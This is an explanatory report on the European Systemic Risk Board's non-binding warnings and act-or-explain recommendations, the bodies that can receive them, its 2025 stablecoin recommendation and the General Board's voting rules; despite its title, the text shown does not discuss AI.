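# The European Systemic Risk Board's Warnings and Act-or-Explain Recommendations, and What AI Expert Alerts Could Copy

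## What the European Systemic Risk Board is and why it has no binding powers

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the European Union body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, rather than to a single bank, insurer or fund. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, in which the governments of the member states sit, established it in response to the 2008 financial crisis through *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). The ESRB is based in Frankfurt am Main, and the President of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs it.

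The ESRB cannot issue binding orders. It can issue warnings, which identify a significant risk to the system without prescribing a remedy, and recommendations, which propose remedial action and set a timeline for it. The authority, state or institution that receives either one is called the addressee. The addressee of a recommendation must report what it has done and justify any inaction, a duty known as "act or explain". Lawyers class warnings and recommendations as soft law, meaning official acts that are not legally binding but can still have practical or indirect legal effects.

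### The gap that the 2008 crisis exposed

Before the crisis, financial supervision in Europe consisted mostly of national authorities checking individual firms. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which led to the ESRB's founding law, the European Commission criticised supervisors for assessing the balance sheets of single institutions with too little thought for how those institutions affected one another. This is microprudential supervision. Macroprudential oversight concerns the stability of the whole financial system, which a practice can endanger when many firms adopt it, even if it looks tolerable in each firm. A supervisor responsible for one bank is badly placed to see such a danger. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2009), the impact assessment that accompanied the proposal, gave the example of pay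 policies, some of which may have encouraged excessive risk-taking at certain institutions and, in aggregate, helped to put the wider system at risk.

In the recitals of the 2010 text (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law), the European Parliament and Council noted that responsibility for macroprudential analysis was split among authorities at different levels. No mechanism ensured that someone would identify a risk to the system, issue a clear warning and make sure it led to action.

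In November 2008 the Commission asked a group of experts under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to recommend reforms. The group reported on 25 February 2009 and called for an EU-level body to oversee risk in the financial system as a whole, and for a network in which national supervisors would work with three new European authorities. It also wanted follow-up to risk warnings to be mandatory. According to the group, many people had voiced concern before the crisis, but nobody had been obliged to act on it. The group also said that macroprudential oversight means little unless it can somehow influence the supervision of individual firms, a point the legislators later repeated in their recitals.

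The heads of state and government endorsed the plan in the spring and summer of 2009, the Commission published its proposals that September, and Parliament and the Council adopted the ESRB regulation on 24 November 2010. The resulting European System of Financial Supervision consists of the ESRB, the national supervisors, three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), and a Joint Committee of the ESAs. One ESA covers banking, one covers insurance and occupational pensions, and one covers securities markets.

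### Systemic risk, and what the ESRB does about it

The ESRB's work centres on systemic risk, which Article 2(c) defines as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy, whether across the EU or in individual member states. The 2010 wording referred only to the internal market and the real economy, and the explicit mention of individual member states was added in 2019. The definition is deliberately broad about where disruption may start, since any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree.

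A financial firm's systemic importance depends mainly on its size, how easily others could replace its services if it failed, and how closely it is linked to the rest of the system, according to work by international bodies that the European Parliament and Council drew on in their recitals. Its importance also varies with the economic environment, so any list of systemic firms needs to be updated over time.

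Article 3(2) gives the ESRB ten tasks:

- (a) determine, collect and analyse the information it needs;
- (b) identify systemic risks and rank them by priority;
- (c) issue warnings where it deems such risks significant, and publish them where appropriate;
- (d) issue recommendations for remedial action, and publish them where appropriate;
- (e) send the Council a confidential warning and an assessment when it finds that an emergency may arise, so that the Council can consider declaring one;
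- (f) monitor the follow-up to its warnings and recommendations;
- (g) cooperate with the rest of the supervisory system, and develop with the ESAs a shared set of risk indicators, the "risk dashboard";
- (h) take part, where appropriate, in the Joint Committee of the ESAs;
- (i) coordinate with international organisations such as the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, and with the relevant bodies of non-EU countries;
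- (j) carry out related tasks under other EU legislation.

That last item covers many tasks. In a note on simplifying its work, the ESRB (2025) counted around 90 that EU legislators had assigned to it outside its own regulation.

In its latest annual report, the ESRB (2026) describes its mandate as identifying and mitigating systemic risks. Article 3(1) requires it only to "contribute to the prevention or mitigation" of them. The difference matters because other institutions control the measures that would reduce a risk, such as a higher capital requirement for banks or a change in the law.

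The European Systemic Risk Board has five bodies. The General Board, made up mainly of central bank governors and heads of EU authorities, makes the decisions. The Steering Committee prepares the General Board's meetings and monitors ongoing work. The Secretariat handles day-to-day business and supplies analysis and statistics. The Advisory Scientific Committee includes 15 experts from academia and other sectors, and the Advisory Technical Committee includes representatives of central banks, supervisors and EU bodies.

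The ECB chairs the ESRB and also runs its Secretariat, under a separate Council regulation. The Commission planned from the start that the ECB would bear the cost.

### Why the legislators chose warnings and recommendations

In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared three options for how authorities should respond to what the ESRB told them. They could be free to ignore it, required to comply by a deadline, or required to either comply or explain why they had not. The Commission scored each option with pluses and minuses, using the purely advisory option as the baseline, with a score of zero. Binding force and comply-or-explain each received two pluses for effectiveness, but binding force scored negatively on efficiency and coherence, while comply-or-explain scored positively on both. These marks are officials' judgements and carry less weight than the reasoning behind them,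 since it is hardly obvious that a duty to explain should work as well as a duty to obey.

Unlike a central bank that targets inflation, a body that monitors systemic risk has no number to aim at, so any warning it gives will be partly subjective. But the earlier the authorities act, the less the action is likely to cost and the less likely the risk is to materialise. The Commission therefore wanted to encourage early action without dictating measures on uncertain grounds. It judged that binding powers were probably "too rigid and too simplistic" and that disputes over them might end up in court. The ESRB's purpose would be to raise awareness and start an early discussion with addressees about how to react.

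The Commission also noted that the ESRB could not have binding powers without legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. The ESRB does not have legal personality. The European Parliament and Council stated this in recital 15 of the regulation, no article confers it, and neither of the later amendments changed this.

But the lack of legal personality cannot be the whole explanation, because it was itself a choice. In the same package, and under the same treaty article, the Commission proposed that the three ESAs should be able to take binding decisions, for example to settle disputes between national supervisors. It distinguished the ESRB by "the wide scope and the sensitivity of its missions". An ESA's binding decisions concern the application of EU financial rules, while the ESRB may comment on any aspect of the financial system that could generate a systemic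 risk, and may address its comments to whole member states. The Commission had also ruled out letting the ESAs adopt binding technical standards by themselves, because this would give them discretionary powers and require a treaty change. It did not extend that argument to the ESRB, but the argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a body that mainly makes judgements about uncertain risks.

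The regulation's treaty basis fits this reading. Parliament and the Council founded the ESRB on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows them to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. To justify creating a new body on that basis, they cited a 2006 judgment, *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that the legislature might set up a body to help with harmonisation where "non-binding supporting and framework measures" seemed appropriate. The ESRB's warnings and recommendations fall within that description, whereas a power to give orders to governments would have needed some further justification.

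Because the ESRB would have no binding powers, it had to rely on influence. The Commission called it a "reputational" body, whose senior members would sway policymakers and supervisors through moral authority, so the choice of chair mattered. The Commission had proposed an election among the central bankers on the General Board. Sylvie Goulard, who steered the file through Parliament's economic affairs committee, thought this too weak. She explained in the committee's report (European Parliament, 2010) that the ESRB had no binding power and "ultimately, perhaps it needs to go further", but that for the time being it should at least have a president whom everyone could identify and respect. She proposed giving the post to the President of the ECB automatically. The 2010 regulation did so for a first term of five years, and the 2019 amendment made this permanent.

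Goulard's committee tried to strengthen the ESRB in other ways. It wanted the ESRB itself to declare emergencies, financial institutions to supply data at the ESRB's request, and the risk dashboard to serve as the basis for a supervisory rating of large cross-border institutions. Parltrack's *Macro-prudential oversight of the financial system*, a record of the legislation's passage through the EU institutions, shows how much of these proposals survived.

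When the full Parliament voted in July 2010, by 612 votes to 40 with 37 abstentions, its text already left it to the Commission to declare an emergency. Under the regulation as adopted, the ESRB sends the Council a confidential warning, and the Council decides whether there is an emergency. The adopted regulation also dropped the duty on financial institutions and kept the dashboard without the rating.

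The committee kept act or explain for recommendations. Its amendments dealt with who should be told of an unsatisfactory answer, above all Parliament itself, and sought to let Parliament question the addressee. The legislative history shows real disagreement about how strong the ESRB should be, but the main demands from its strongest supporters did not include a power to bind addressees. There was little regret at first, as the stakeholders the Commission consulted for its 2014 review were satisfied with the non-binding arrangement.

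### How the ESRB gets its information

The ESRB relies on its reputation, so it needs good data, and it also depends on others for that. Article 15 obliges the ESAs, the EU's central banks, the Commission, and the national supervisory and statistics authorities to provide all the information the ESRB needs for its tasks, but it doesn't give the ESRB power to demand information from a bank or an insurer.

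When the ESRB needs information, it must follow a fixed order, first taking account of existing official statistics. It may then ask the ESAs, as a rule for summary or aggregate figures from which nobody can identify an individual institution. If the ESAs do not have the information or do not supply it in time, the ESRB may turn to the central banks, the national supervisors or the national statistics authorities, and after them to the member state concerned. The Commission had favoured going through the ESAs partly because this would not add to firms' reporting burden, and partly because it would make the two levels of supervision work together.

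Aggregate data are sometimes not enough, because one institution may be large or connected enough to threaten the system by itself. The ESRB may then ask for data on that institution, but only in a reasoned request that explains why the data are systemically relevant and why they are necessary given the state of the market. If the information is supervisory, the ESRB must first consult the relevant ESA. If the ESA finds the request unjustified or disproportionate, it sends the request back and asks for further justification. Once the ESRB has provided this, the authorities that received the request must hand over the data if they have legal access to them. An ESA can therefore delay a request, but Article 15 gives it no veto after the ESRB has provided the further justification.

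The ECB found these procedures too restrictive. In its opinion on the 2014 review, as summarised by Parltrack, it asked for rules on firm-level data better suited to the ESRB's needs. Legislators have since made modest changes. The 2010 compromise required the ESRB to consult an ESA before every request for non-aggregate data, while the 2019 version requires this only when the data are supervisory.

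A 2025 amendment deals mainly with what happens to data after the ESRB obtains them. The ESRB must now share information it obtained from one authority with another that requests it and is entitled to it under EU law. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *European Systemic Risk Board*, the aim is for data to be reported once and then reused. The ESRB may also release anonymised data for research, with the consent of the authority that first obtained them. By 11 November 2027, the ESRB must report to the Commission on any legal obstacles that still prevent it from exchanging information.

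### The text in force

The law that now applies is the 2010 regulation as amended by Regulation (EU) 2019/2176 and Regulation (EU) 2025/2088. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, merges the three in a consolidated version dated 10 November 2025, which it still listed as current at the end of August 2026. The authentic texts are those in the Official Journal. In December 2025 the ESRB announced that it had prepared legislative changes to simplify its tasks, for the Commission to consider, so another amendment may follow.

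## Who can receive a warning or recommendation, and what it must contain

Article 16 of the ESRB regulation sets out when the ESRB issues a warning or a recommendation, who may receive it and who else gets a copy. The European Parliament and Council rewrote the rules on addressees and copies in 2019. The rule on when to act, in paragraph 1, and the requirement for a colour-coded scale of risk, in paragraph 4, both date from 2010.

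### The trigger

Paragraph 1 applies when the ESRB identifies "significant risks" to its objective of helping to prevent or mitigate systemic risk. The ESRB then "shall provide warnings" and, "where appropriate", issue recommendations for remedial action, which may include new legislation. On its face, this requires warnings but makes recommendations optional.

The ESRB must warn of significant risks, but it decides which risks are significant, because the regulation sets no threshold and Article 3(2)(c) refers to risks "deemed" significant. Parliament, the Council or the Commission can invite the ESRB to examine an issue, but they cannot oblige it to find the risk significant.

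Constâncio, Ingves and Sapir (2013) assessed the ESRB's first two years in *Contribution to the Review of the ESRB*, writing as the ECB's vice-president and the chairs of the ESRB's two advisory committees. In July and September 2011, during the European debt crisis, the ESRB sent two confidential warnings as letters to heads of state and finance ministers. It then held back from further warnings, partly because they might have added to market uncertainty and partly because they might have overlapped with messages from the institutions managing the crisis. These are reasons to doubt that a warning would help, but Article 16(1) makes the duty to warn depend only on whether the risk is significant. In three other cases, including Hungary's plan to convert foreign-currency loans, the ESRB took no action because it judged the risk not systemic enough or because the responsible authorities had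 already acted.

The ESRB has issued most of its own-initiative recommendations without first publishing a warning, although the wording of paragraph 1 might suggest that the two always go together. *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a report by a group of the ESRB's senior members, counted 30 recommendations issued on the ESRB's own initiative and only four warnings. The count treats each round of warnings to several countries as one and leaves out the two letters of 2011.

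### The list of addressees

Article 16(2) lists the possible addressees. The list grew considerably in 2019.

| Addressee | 2010 text | Since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The EU | Yes | Yes |
| Member states | Yes | Yes |
| The three ESAs | Yes | Yes |
| National supervisory authorities | Yes | Yes |
| National macroprudential authorities | No | Yes |
| The ECB | No | Yes, for its banking supervision tasks |
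| National resolution authorities, which deal with failing banks | No | Yes |
| The Single Resolution Board, which does the same for the banking union | No | Yes |
| The Commission | Recommendations only, on EU legislation | Recommendations only, on EU legislation |

Most of the additions reflect the creation of the banking union, in which euro-area countries share bank supervision and the handling of failing banks, and which other EU countries may join. The ECB became a bank supervisor, but the only bank supervisors to which the ESRB could address warnings and recommendations were still the national ones. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2017) called this an "asymmetry" and added the ECB to the list. The text that Parliament and the Council adopted also includes national macroprudential authorities, resolution authorities and the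 Single Resolution Board, which were not in the Commission's draft.

Constâncio and colleagues had already asked in 2013 for the addressees to include national macroprudential authorities, which apply measures such as extra capital requirements for banks. They noted that the ESRB had found it necessary to name these authorities as addressees in a 2012 recommendation on bank funding.

The ESRB can address warnings and recommendations to the ECB only about the supervisory tasks that a 2013 regulation gave the ECB, not about monetary policy. Even so, the President of the ECB now chairs a body that can send recommendations to the ECB. Constâncio and colleagues had identified this as the main conflict of interest that the banking union would create for the ESRB.

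When the ESRB addresses a national supervisor, it must also inform the member state concerned. In practice, "member state" includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the European Economic Area countries outside the EU, which have also adopted the regulation. The ESRB sent warnings to Iceland and Norway in 2019 and to Liechtenstein in 2021.

#### The Commission

The Commission is not in the main list, but a separate sentence at the end of Article 16(2) allows the ESRB to address recommendations to it "in respect of the relevant Union legislation". This reflects the Commission's role in drafting the proposals on which Parliament and the Council decide. The sentence does not mention warnings. In the October 2025 recommendation discussed below, the ESRB used this provision to ask the Commission to interpret an existing law in a particular way, rather than to propose a new one.

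#### Whether the list is closed

Under Article 16(2), the ESRB addresses its warnings and recommendations "in particular" to the bodies on the list. Constâncio and colleagues observed that these words could mean the list is not exhaustive. But the 2010 version of Article 17, which contains the duty to act or explain, named its own addressees without the words "in particular". The ESRB could arguably have sent a recommendation to a body outside the list, but that body would have had no duty to answer.

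The 2019 amendment brought the two articles closer together but did not remove this difficulty. Article 17 now applies to the "addressees listed in Article 16(2)", so the duty to answer still depends on being on the list. The legislators also added four kinds of addressee by name, which suggests that they did not want to rely on "in particular". That phrase probably leaves the ESRB free to write to others, but an unlisted body would have no duty to answer a recommendation, and that duty is what distinguishes a recommendation from ordinary advice.

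#### Why private firms are absent

Every addressee is a public body or a state. The regulation gives no explicit reason for leaving out banks, insurers and funds, but its design suggests that the ESRB is supposed to influence individual firms through their supervisors, who have the legal powers to make firms change their behaviour. Under the regulation, the ESRB should consult private firms where appropriate.

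A warning can still include advice for private firms that are not its addressees. In September 2022 the ESRB published a general warning about the financial consequences of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It addressed the warning to the EU and the supervisory community, but also urged private institutions and market participants to prepare for unlikely but severe outcomes.

### How a recommendation differs from a warning

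Unlike a warning, a recommendation comes with a proposed remedy, a timeline and a duty to act or explain. The addressee of a warning does not have to reply. The General Board needs a larger majority to adopt a recommendation than to adopt a warning.

This creates a small gap in the regulation. Article 3(2)(f) makes the ESRB responsible for monitoring the follow-up to both warnings and recommendations. In the recitals of the 2010 text, the European Parliament and Council expected it to do this "based on reports from addressees". But no article requires an authority that receives a warning to report back, so the ESRB must find out by other means what the authority has done.

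It did this with housing. In 2016, 2019 and 2021 the ESRB warned a total of 18 countries about medium-term vulnerabilities in their residential property markets. According to the ESRB, the warnings led all 18 to tighten policy, mostly through higher capital buffers for banks or limits on borrowing. It later judged the measures sufficient and appropriate in eight countries and inadequate in ten. It then issued recommendations to eight of those ten, and its General Board decided to reassess the other two, Bulgaria and Croatia, in early 2025.

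These results are the ESRB's own assessment of its influence. Countries with overheating housing markets already had reasons to tighten policy, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed. The record does show that the ESRB can start with a warning, then add a deadline and a duty to reply if it finds the response inadequate. A warning was often not enough, since more than half of the countries fell short by the ESRB's standards.

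Warnings and recommendations may be "of either a general or a specific nature". The regulation does not define these words, but the ESRB's practice makes their meaning fairly clear. The housing warnings were specific because each concerned one country's market, while the 2022 warning was general because it covered the whole financial system. Recommendations vary more, and the ESRB sorts them into those that help design the framework for macroprudential policy, those that respond to a particular risk, and those that respond to a risk in a particular country.

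### Confidential copies

When the ESRB sends a warning or recommendation to its addressees, Article 16(3) requires it to send copies at the same time to Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESAs, under strict confidentiality rules. The General Board decides separately whether to publish each warning or recommendation, so some may never become public.

Under the 2010 text, the Council and the Commission always received a copy, the ESAs received one only if the addressee was a national supervisor, and Parliament was not on the list. When the Commission proposed widening the list, it cited the need "to strengthen democratic control and transparency". Unlike the Commission's draft, the final text also obliges the General Board, where appropriate, to require an agreement to protect the confidentiality of documents that are not public.

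The copies are also meant to increase the "influence and legitimacy" of the ESRB's warnings and recommendations, as the European Parliament and Council explained in the recitals. A finance ministry might ignore a letter from the ESRB more easily if the other governments in the Council did not know about it. Under the recitals, the ESRB should also send each text, as soon as it is adopted, to the Economic and Financial Committee, which prepares the Council's discussions.

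### The colour-coded scale

Article 16(4) requires the ESRB to work with the rest of the supervisory system to develop a colour-coded system for levels of risk. Once the criteria for classifying risks are in place, the ESRB's warnings and recommendations must indicate the category of the risk "where appropriate".

The ESRB was slow to start on its colour system for risks. In 2013 Constâncio and colleagues reported that it had given priority to the risk dashboard, first published in September 2012. They found it unclear whether legislators meant the colours to help the ESRB assess risks or only to help it communicate them. They suggested starting with a note explaining how the ESRB had chosen its colours, and leaving a full analytical framework for later.

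The ESRB now uses a colour scale in its regular risk assessments. The assessment of March 2026, presented in the *Annual Report 2025*, uses yellow for a systemic risk, orange for an elevated one and red for a severe one, and it classes a sharp and disorderly fall in financial markets as severe. The ESRB has been slower to connect the scale with its warnings and recommendations, which Article 16(4) requires. In 2024 its senior members still described integrating the dashboard, the colour-coded assessment and the warnings and recommendations as a goal. The recommendation of October 2025 assigns no colour to the risk it describes.

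### The emergency warning

The confidential emergency warning under Article 3(2)(e) goes only to the Council, and the rules in Article 16(2) and (3) do not apply to it. If the Council decides that an emergency exists, it addresses its decision to the ESAs, which then gain additional powers. The recitals describe the danger as one that could "seriously jeopardise" the orderly functioning of financial markets or the stability of all or part of the EU's financial system.

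The ESRB's founding regulation calls this document a confidential warning, while the ESAs' founding regulations called it a confidential recommendation. Constâncio and colleagues thought "warning" better matched the legislators' intention, because a recommendation would trigger the act-or-explain mechanism.

The ESRB did not use the procedure during the worst of the European debt crisis, and neither the Commission nor the ESAs asked the Council to declare an emergency. According to Constâncio and colleagues, one concern was that markets would become more volatile if the declaration became known. There was also doubt about what extra powers the ESAs would gain. Critics added that the procedure involved too many institutions for a crisis, and that the word "emergency" itself made it difficult to use. These objections are serious because an emergency tool has little value if the authorities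 fear that using it will make the emergency worse. Constâncio and colleagues asked the legislators to review the procedure, but the wording of Article 3(2)(e) has not changed since 2010.

### A recommendation in detail: stablecoins in October 2025

The ESRB's General Board adopted its *Recommendation on third-country multi-issuer stablecoin schemes* (2025) on 25 September 2025. The ESRB published it on 20 October, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 21 November. Stablecoins are crypto-assets designed to keep a steady value, usually backed by reserves such as cash or bank deposits. The recommendation covers schemes in which a company in the EU and a company outside it jointly issue stablecoins that holders can treat as interchangeable. Each company holds part of the reserves under the laws of its own jurisdiction.

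Token holders could start a run on the European part of the reserves. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCAR) prohibits issuers from charging a fee when holders exchange their tokens for money. In a crisis, holders outside the EU might therefore demand their money from the EU issuer, whose reserves might not cover their claims. The other company could send reserves to Europe, but the authorities in its country might block the transfer. MiCAR does not explicitly allow or forbid such schemes, and national supervisors disagree about whether they are legal. By September 2025, two issuers in such schemes had been authorised in the EU.

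#### Its parts

The document opens with its legal basis, including Articles 16 to 18 of the ESRB regulation, followed by 22 recitals. The first 11 describe the schemes, their risks and the reasons for acting without delay. Recital 12 describes the risks as "deemed significant to Union financial stability", which connects this analysis to the legal trigger. The rest explain the purpose of each measure.

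Section 1 contains ten recommendations, labelled A to J. Section 2, on implementation, defines the terms, sets criteria for compliance (such as proportionality and avoiding regulatory arbitrage), gives the deadlines and explains how the ESRB will monitor the response.

#### Its addressees and deadlines

Each recommendation names the authority that should act, and there is no separate list of addressees. Two of the European Supervisory Authorities, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), appear repeatedly.

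| | Main addressee | Action requested | Report due by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Commission | Treat the schemes as not permitted under MiCAR | 2025 |
| B | Commission | Propose a framework for judging whether other countries' rules are equivalent to MiCAR | 2026 |
| C | Commission | Establish agreements with other countries on overseeing the schemes | 2026 |
| D | Commission | Assess obstacles to moving reserves between jurisdictions | 2026 |
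| E | Commission | Amend MiCAR so that taking part in a scheme counts towards supervision by the EBA | 2026 |
| F | EBA | Update its guidelines and standards, including those on stress tests | 2027 |
| G | ESMA | Continue aligning national supervision of crypto-asset service providers | 2027 |
| H | EBA or national supervisor | Require proof that the financial institutions behind a scheme can sell assets and transfer funds promptly | 2026 |
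| I | EBA or national supervisor | Require reliable data on tokens, their holders and the reserves | 2026 |
| J | ESMA | Issue guidance on disclosing the risks to buyers | 2026 |

The ESRB can reach private firms without addressing recommendations to them. In Recommendation H, for example, it asks the supervisor to require the EU issuer to provide evidence about the banks that support a scheme. Recommendation E is less carefully worded. In it, the ESRB asks the Commission to "amend" two articles of MiCAR, although the Commission can only propose amendments to Parliament and the Council.

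Recommendation A takes priority over the other nine. In its press release, the ESRB (2025) described a two-pronged strategy that starts with the Commission stating that MiCAR does not permit the schemes, which would remove the risk at its source. If the Commission does not do this, the authorities should introduce the safeguards in Recommendations B to J, which would make the schemes safer if they continued.

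The regulation requires a timeline for the policy response, but the formal deadlines in the recommendation are for reporting on implementation. The press release presents them as deadlines for the measures, with the Commission acting by the end of 2025 and most safeguards in place by the end of 2026. An addressee could reasonably treat them as both, since it can hardly report on implementation before it has acted or decided not to.

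#### The early response

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission signalled in statements to the press in October 2025 that it did not share the major concerns of the ESRB and the ECB. The EBA accepted that mass redemptions were an inherent risk, but said that their severity depended on a stablecoin's business model and scale. The journalist Elizabeth Howcroft reported that the EBA was waiting for the Commission to clarify whether MiCAR allowed the schemes.

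The deadline for Recommendation A, which concerns jointly issued stablecoins, passed at the end of 2025. By July 2026 the Commission had opened consultations on a wide-ranging review of MiCAR that could lead to a change in the law. According to the trade publication Ledger Insights, jointly issued stablecoins received significant attention in the consultations.

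## Who sits on the General Board and how it votes

The General Board, which adopts the ESRB's warnings and recommendations, has 37 voting members, most of them central bankers.

### The voting members

Article 6(1) of the ESRB regulation lists the members who can vote.

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| President and Vice-President of the ECB | 2 |
| Governors of the national central banks, or their substitutes | 27 |
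| Representative of the Commission | 1 |
| Chairs of the three ESAs | 3 |
| Chair and two Vice-Chairs of the Advisory Scientific Committee | 3 |
| Chair of the Advisory Technical Committee | 1 |
| Total | 37 |

Each voting member has one vote. In the recitals of the 2010 text, the European Parliament and Council specified that votes on warnings and recommendations should not be weighted, so Malta's central bank governor has the same voting power as Germany's.

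The national seats normally go to central bank governors. Since 2019, a member state has been able to nominate a senior official from another authority to take the governor's seat and vote. That authority must be the one designated to apply macroprudential measures under EU banking law, and it must have the leading role in financial stability within its area of competence. If every country sends its governor, central bankers hold 29 of the 37 votes, or 78%.

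The board appoints the four members who represent the advisory committees, on a proposal from the ESRB's Chair. One person can hold two of the 37 seats. In 2011 Stefan Ingves was both governor of the Swedish central bank and chair of the Advisory Technical Committee, according to *Fledgling referee of systemic risk*, an opinion piece from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The regulation leaves unclear whether such a person may vote twice. The calculations below assume 37 different people.

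The President of the ECB is the Chair and has two Vice-Chairs. The national voting members elect the first Vice-Chair from among themselves for a five-year term, renewable once, and should aim for a balance between countries inside and outside the banking union. The chair of the Joint Committee of the ESAs is the second Vice-Chair. All three must explain at a public hearing in the European Parliament how they intend to carry out their duties. The ESRB's web page *General Board* lists Christine Lagarde as Chair, Olli Rehn as first Vice-Chair and Verena Ross as second Vice-Chair.

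### The members without a vote

Each member state also sends a senior official who can speak but not vote. This person usually comes from a supervisory or macroprudential authority, and countries may rotate the seat depending on the topic. If someone other than the governor holds the country's vote, the non-voting seat goes to the central bank.

Three other non-voting members hold EU posts:

- the President of the Economic and Financial Committee, who provides a link to finance ministries;
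- the Chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, which runs its banking supervision;
- the Chair of the Single Resolution Board.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway each have two non-voting seats, one for a supervisor and one for the central bank governor or, in Liechtenstein's case, a finance ministry official. These seats bring the board to 73 members. A member of the college of the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors how those three countries apply EU internal market rules, may also attend when a topic concerns the authority's work.

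### Meetings

The board meets at least four times a year, in March, June, September and December. The Chair or one-third of the voting members (13 people) can call an extraordinary meeting.

The 14-member Steering Committee examines the agenda and papers before General Board meetings. Board members should receive the papers for an ordinary meeting at least ten days in advance, and any five can have an item removed from the agenda if its papers arrive late.

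Members must attend in person and cannot delegate their vote. A member who misses a meeting may send a non-voting substitute. Only a member unable to attend for at least three months may appoint an alternate who can vote. The ESRB's rules of procedure also allow meetings by teleconference unless five voting members object, or ten if the meeting is extraordinary.

### Quorums and majorities

The board should try to reach consensus before it votes. If it does vote, Article 10 sets two kinds of majority:

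- A confidential warning needs a simple majority of the voting members present.
- A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast. So does a decision to publish either a warning or a recommendation.

The General Board needs a quorum of two-thirds of its voting members, or 25 of 37, for a vote to be valid. If fewer attend, the Chair may convene an extraordinary meeting with a quorum of one-third, or 13 members. This lower quorum applies only to extraordinary meetings called for this reason.

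Article 18(1) makes an exception for publication, which always requires the two-thirds quorum. The exception refers to Article 10(3), on majorities, but the lower quorum is in Article 10(4). This looks like a drafting slip, and the word "always" leaves little doubt about what the legislators meant.

The table shows how many votes in favour are needed if everyone present votes.

| Voting members present | Confidential warning | Confidential recommendation | Publication of either |
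|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (full attendance) | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 (normal quorum) | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| 13 (reduced quorum) | 7 | 9 | Not possible |

Seven members could therefore adopt a confidential warning, but only after a first meeting had failed to reach its quorum. The low threshold makes it easier to raise an alarm early, which fits the Commission's original aim.

A warning can stay secret even when most members want it published, because publication requires more votes than adoption. If all 37 members vote and 20 favour both the warning and its publication, the board adopts the warning but cannot publish it, since publication needs 25 votes.

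### What abstentions do

A warning needs the support of more than half of the members present, while a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Read literally, these rules mean abstentions count against a warning but do not affect a recommendation.

Suppose all 37 voting members are present, and 16 vote in favour, 6 vote against and 15 abstain. A warning would fail because it needs 19 votes. A recommendation would pass because it needs only two-thirds of the 22 votes cast, which rounds up to 15. Abstentions can therefore make a recommendation easier to adopt than a warning, even though its formal threshold is higher.

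Absences have a different effect from abstentions. If 12 of the 15 undecided members had been absent, the 25 members present would have been just enough for a quorum. A warning would then have needed only 13 votes, and the 16 supporters would have passed it. A member who attends and abstains in order to stay neutral therefore helps the warning's opponents.

This reversal could happen only if the board were unusually undecided. With 37 members present, it would require at least ten abstentions. A recommendation passes if at least twice as many members vote for it as against it, while a warning fails if no more than half of those present vote for it. Both can be true only if at most 18 members vote in favour and at most half as many vote against, with the rest abstaining.

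Either of two other readings would remove the anomaly. If "members present" meant only members who were present and voted, a warning would also pass, by 16 votes to 6. If an abstention counted as a vote cast, a recommendation would need 25 votes and would fail, like the warning.

The rules of procedure do not settle the question. The voting article in the original rules, Decision ESRB/2011/1, does not mention abstentions, according to the Spanish edition of the Official Journal, the ESRB's *Decisión de la Junta Europea de Riesgo Sistémico* (2011). The article was unchanged in a Swedish version consolidated to April 2017, the ESRB's *Europeiska systemrisknämndens beslut av den 20 januari 2011* (2011). The ESRB's *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 20 March 2020* (2020) changed the article only by rewording its paragraph on the quorum.

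Under the rules, a candidate for first Vice-Chair wins with a simple majority of the votes cast, while the provision for the four elected national seats on the Steering Committee refers to the votes of the members present. The ESRB's drafters evidently knew both formulas, which slightly favours reading each literally. But this is evidence about the rules, and the wording that matters is in the regulation, which Parliament and the Council wrote.

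Nobody outside the ESRB can check how the board has handled abstentions, because its proceedings are confidential. Since 2019 the board has been able to publish an account of its discussions, but only without identifying individual members.

### Ties, secret ballots and written votes

The Chair decides when to call a vote, but must call one if any voting member asks. If five voting members request a secret ballot, the Chair may hold one. Votes about people, such as appointments, are always secret.

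The Chair also has the casting vote in a tie. Under the rules of procedure, this applies both to adopting a warning or recommendation and to deciding whether to publish it. However, a recommendation or a decision to publish needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and in a tie only half are in favour. The rules cannot lower a threshold that the regulation sets, so the casting vote can matter only for a confidential warning.

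The board may also decide in writing unless at least five voting members object. Members normally have at least five working days to consider the matter. Each voting member, or an alternate with a vote, must sign personally, and the decision must appear in the minutes of the next meeting.

The rules do not specify how to count a majority of "members present" when the Board decides without a meeting. They also leave open whether a missing signature blocks the decision or counts as an absence. These gaps matter most for confidential warnings, because the majority for a recommendation is based on votes cast, which the ESRB can count in writing.

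The *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2025* (2025) introduced a quicker procedure for some technical work that EU laws other than the ESRB regulation assign to the ESRB. The General Board's agenda may now include a separate section for items whose substance the Advisory Technical Committee or one of its subgroups has already discussed, but any member can insist on a written vote instead. An annex marks eight tasks for the quicker procedure, all of them consultations or cooperation with other authorities. It also lists several recommendations under EU banking law, but marks none of them for the quicker procedure.

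### How the board makes an act public

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council noted that publicity can encourage compliance "in certain circumstances". Article 18 and the rules of procedure set out these steps:

1. The ESRB informs the Council early enough for it to react.
2. The board votes, with at least 25 voting members taking part and two-thirds of the votes cast in favour.
3. The ESRB informs the addressees before it publishes.
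4. The ESRB posts the text on its website and publishes it in the Official Journal in all the EU's official languages.
5. The addressees may publish their own views and reasoning in response.

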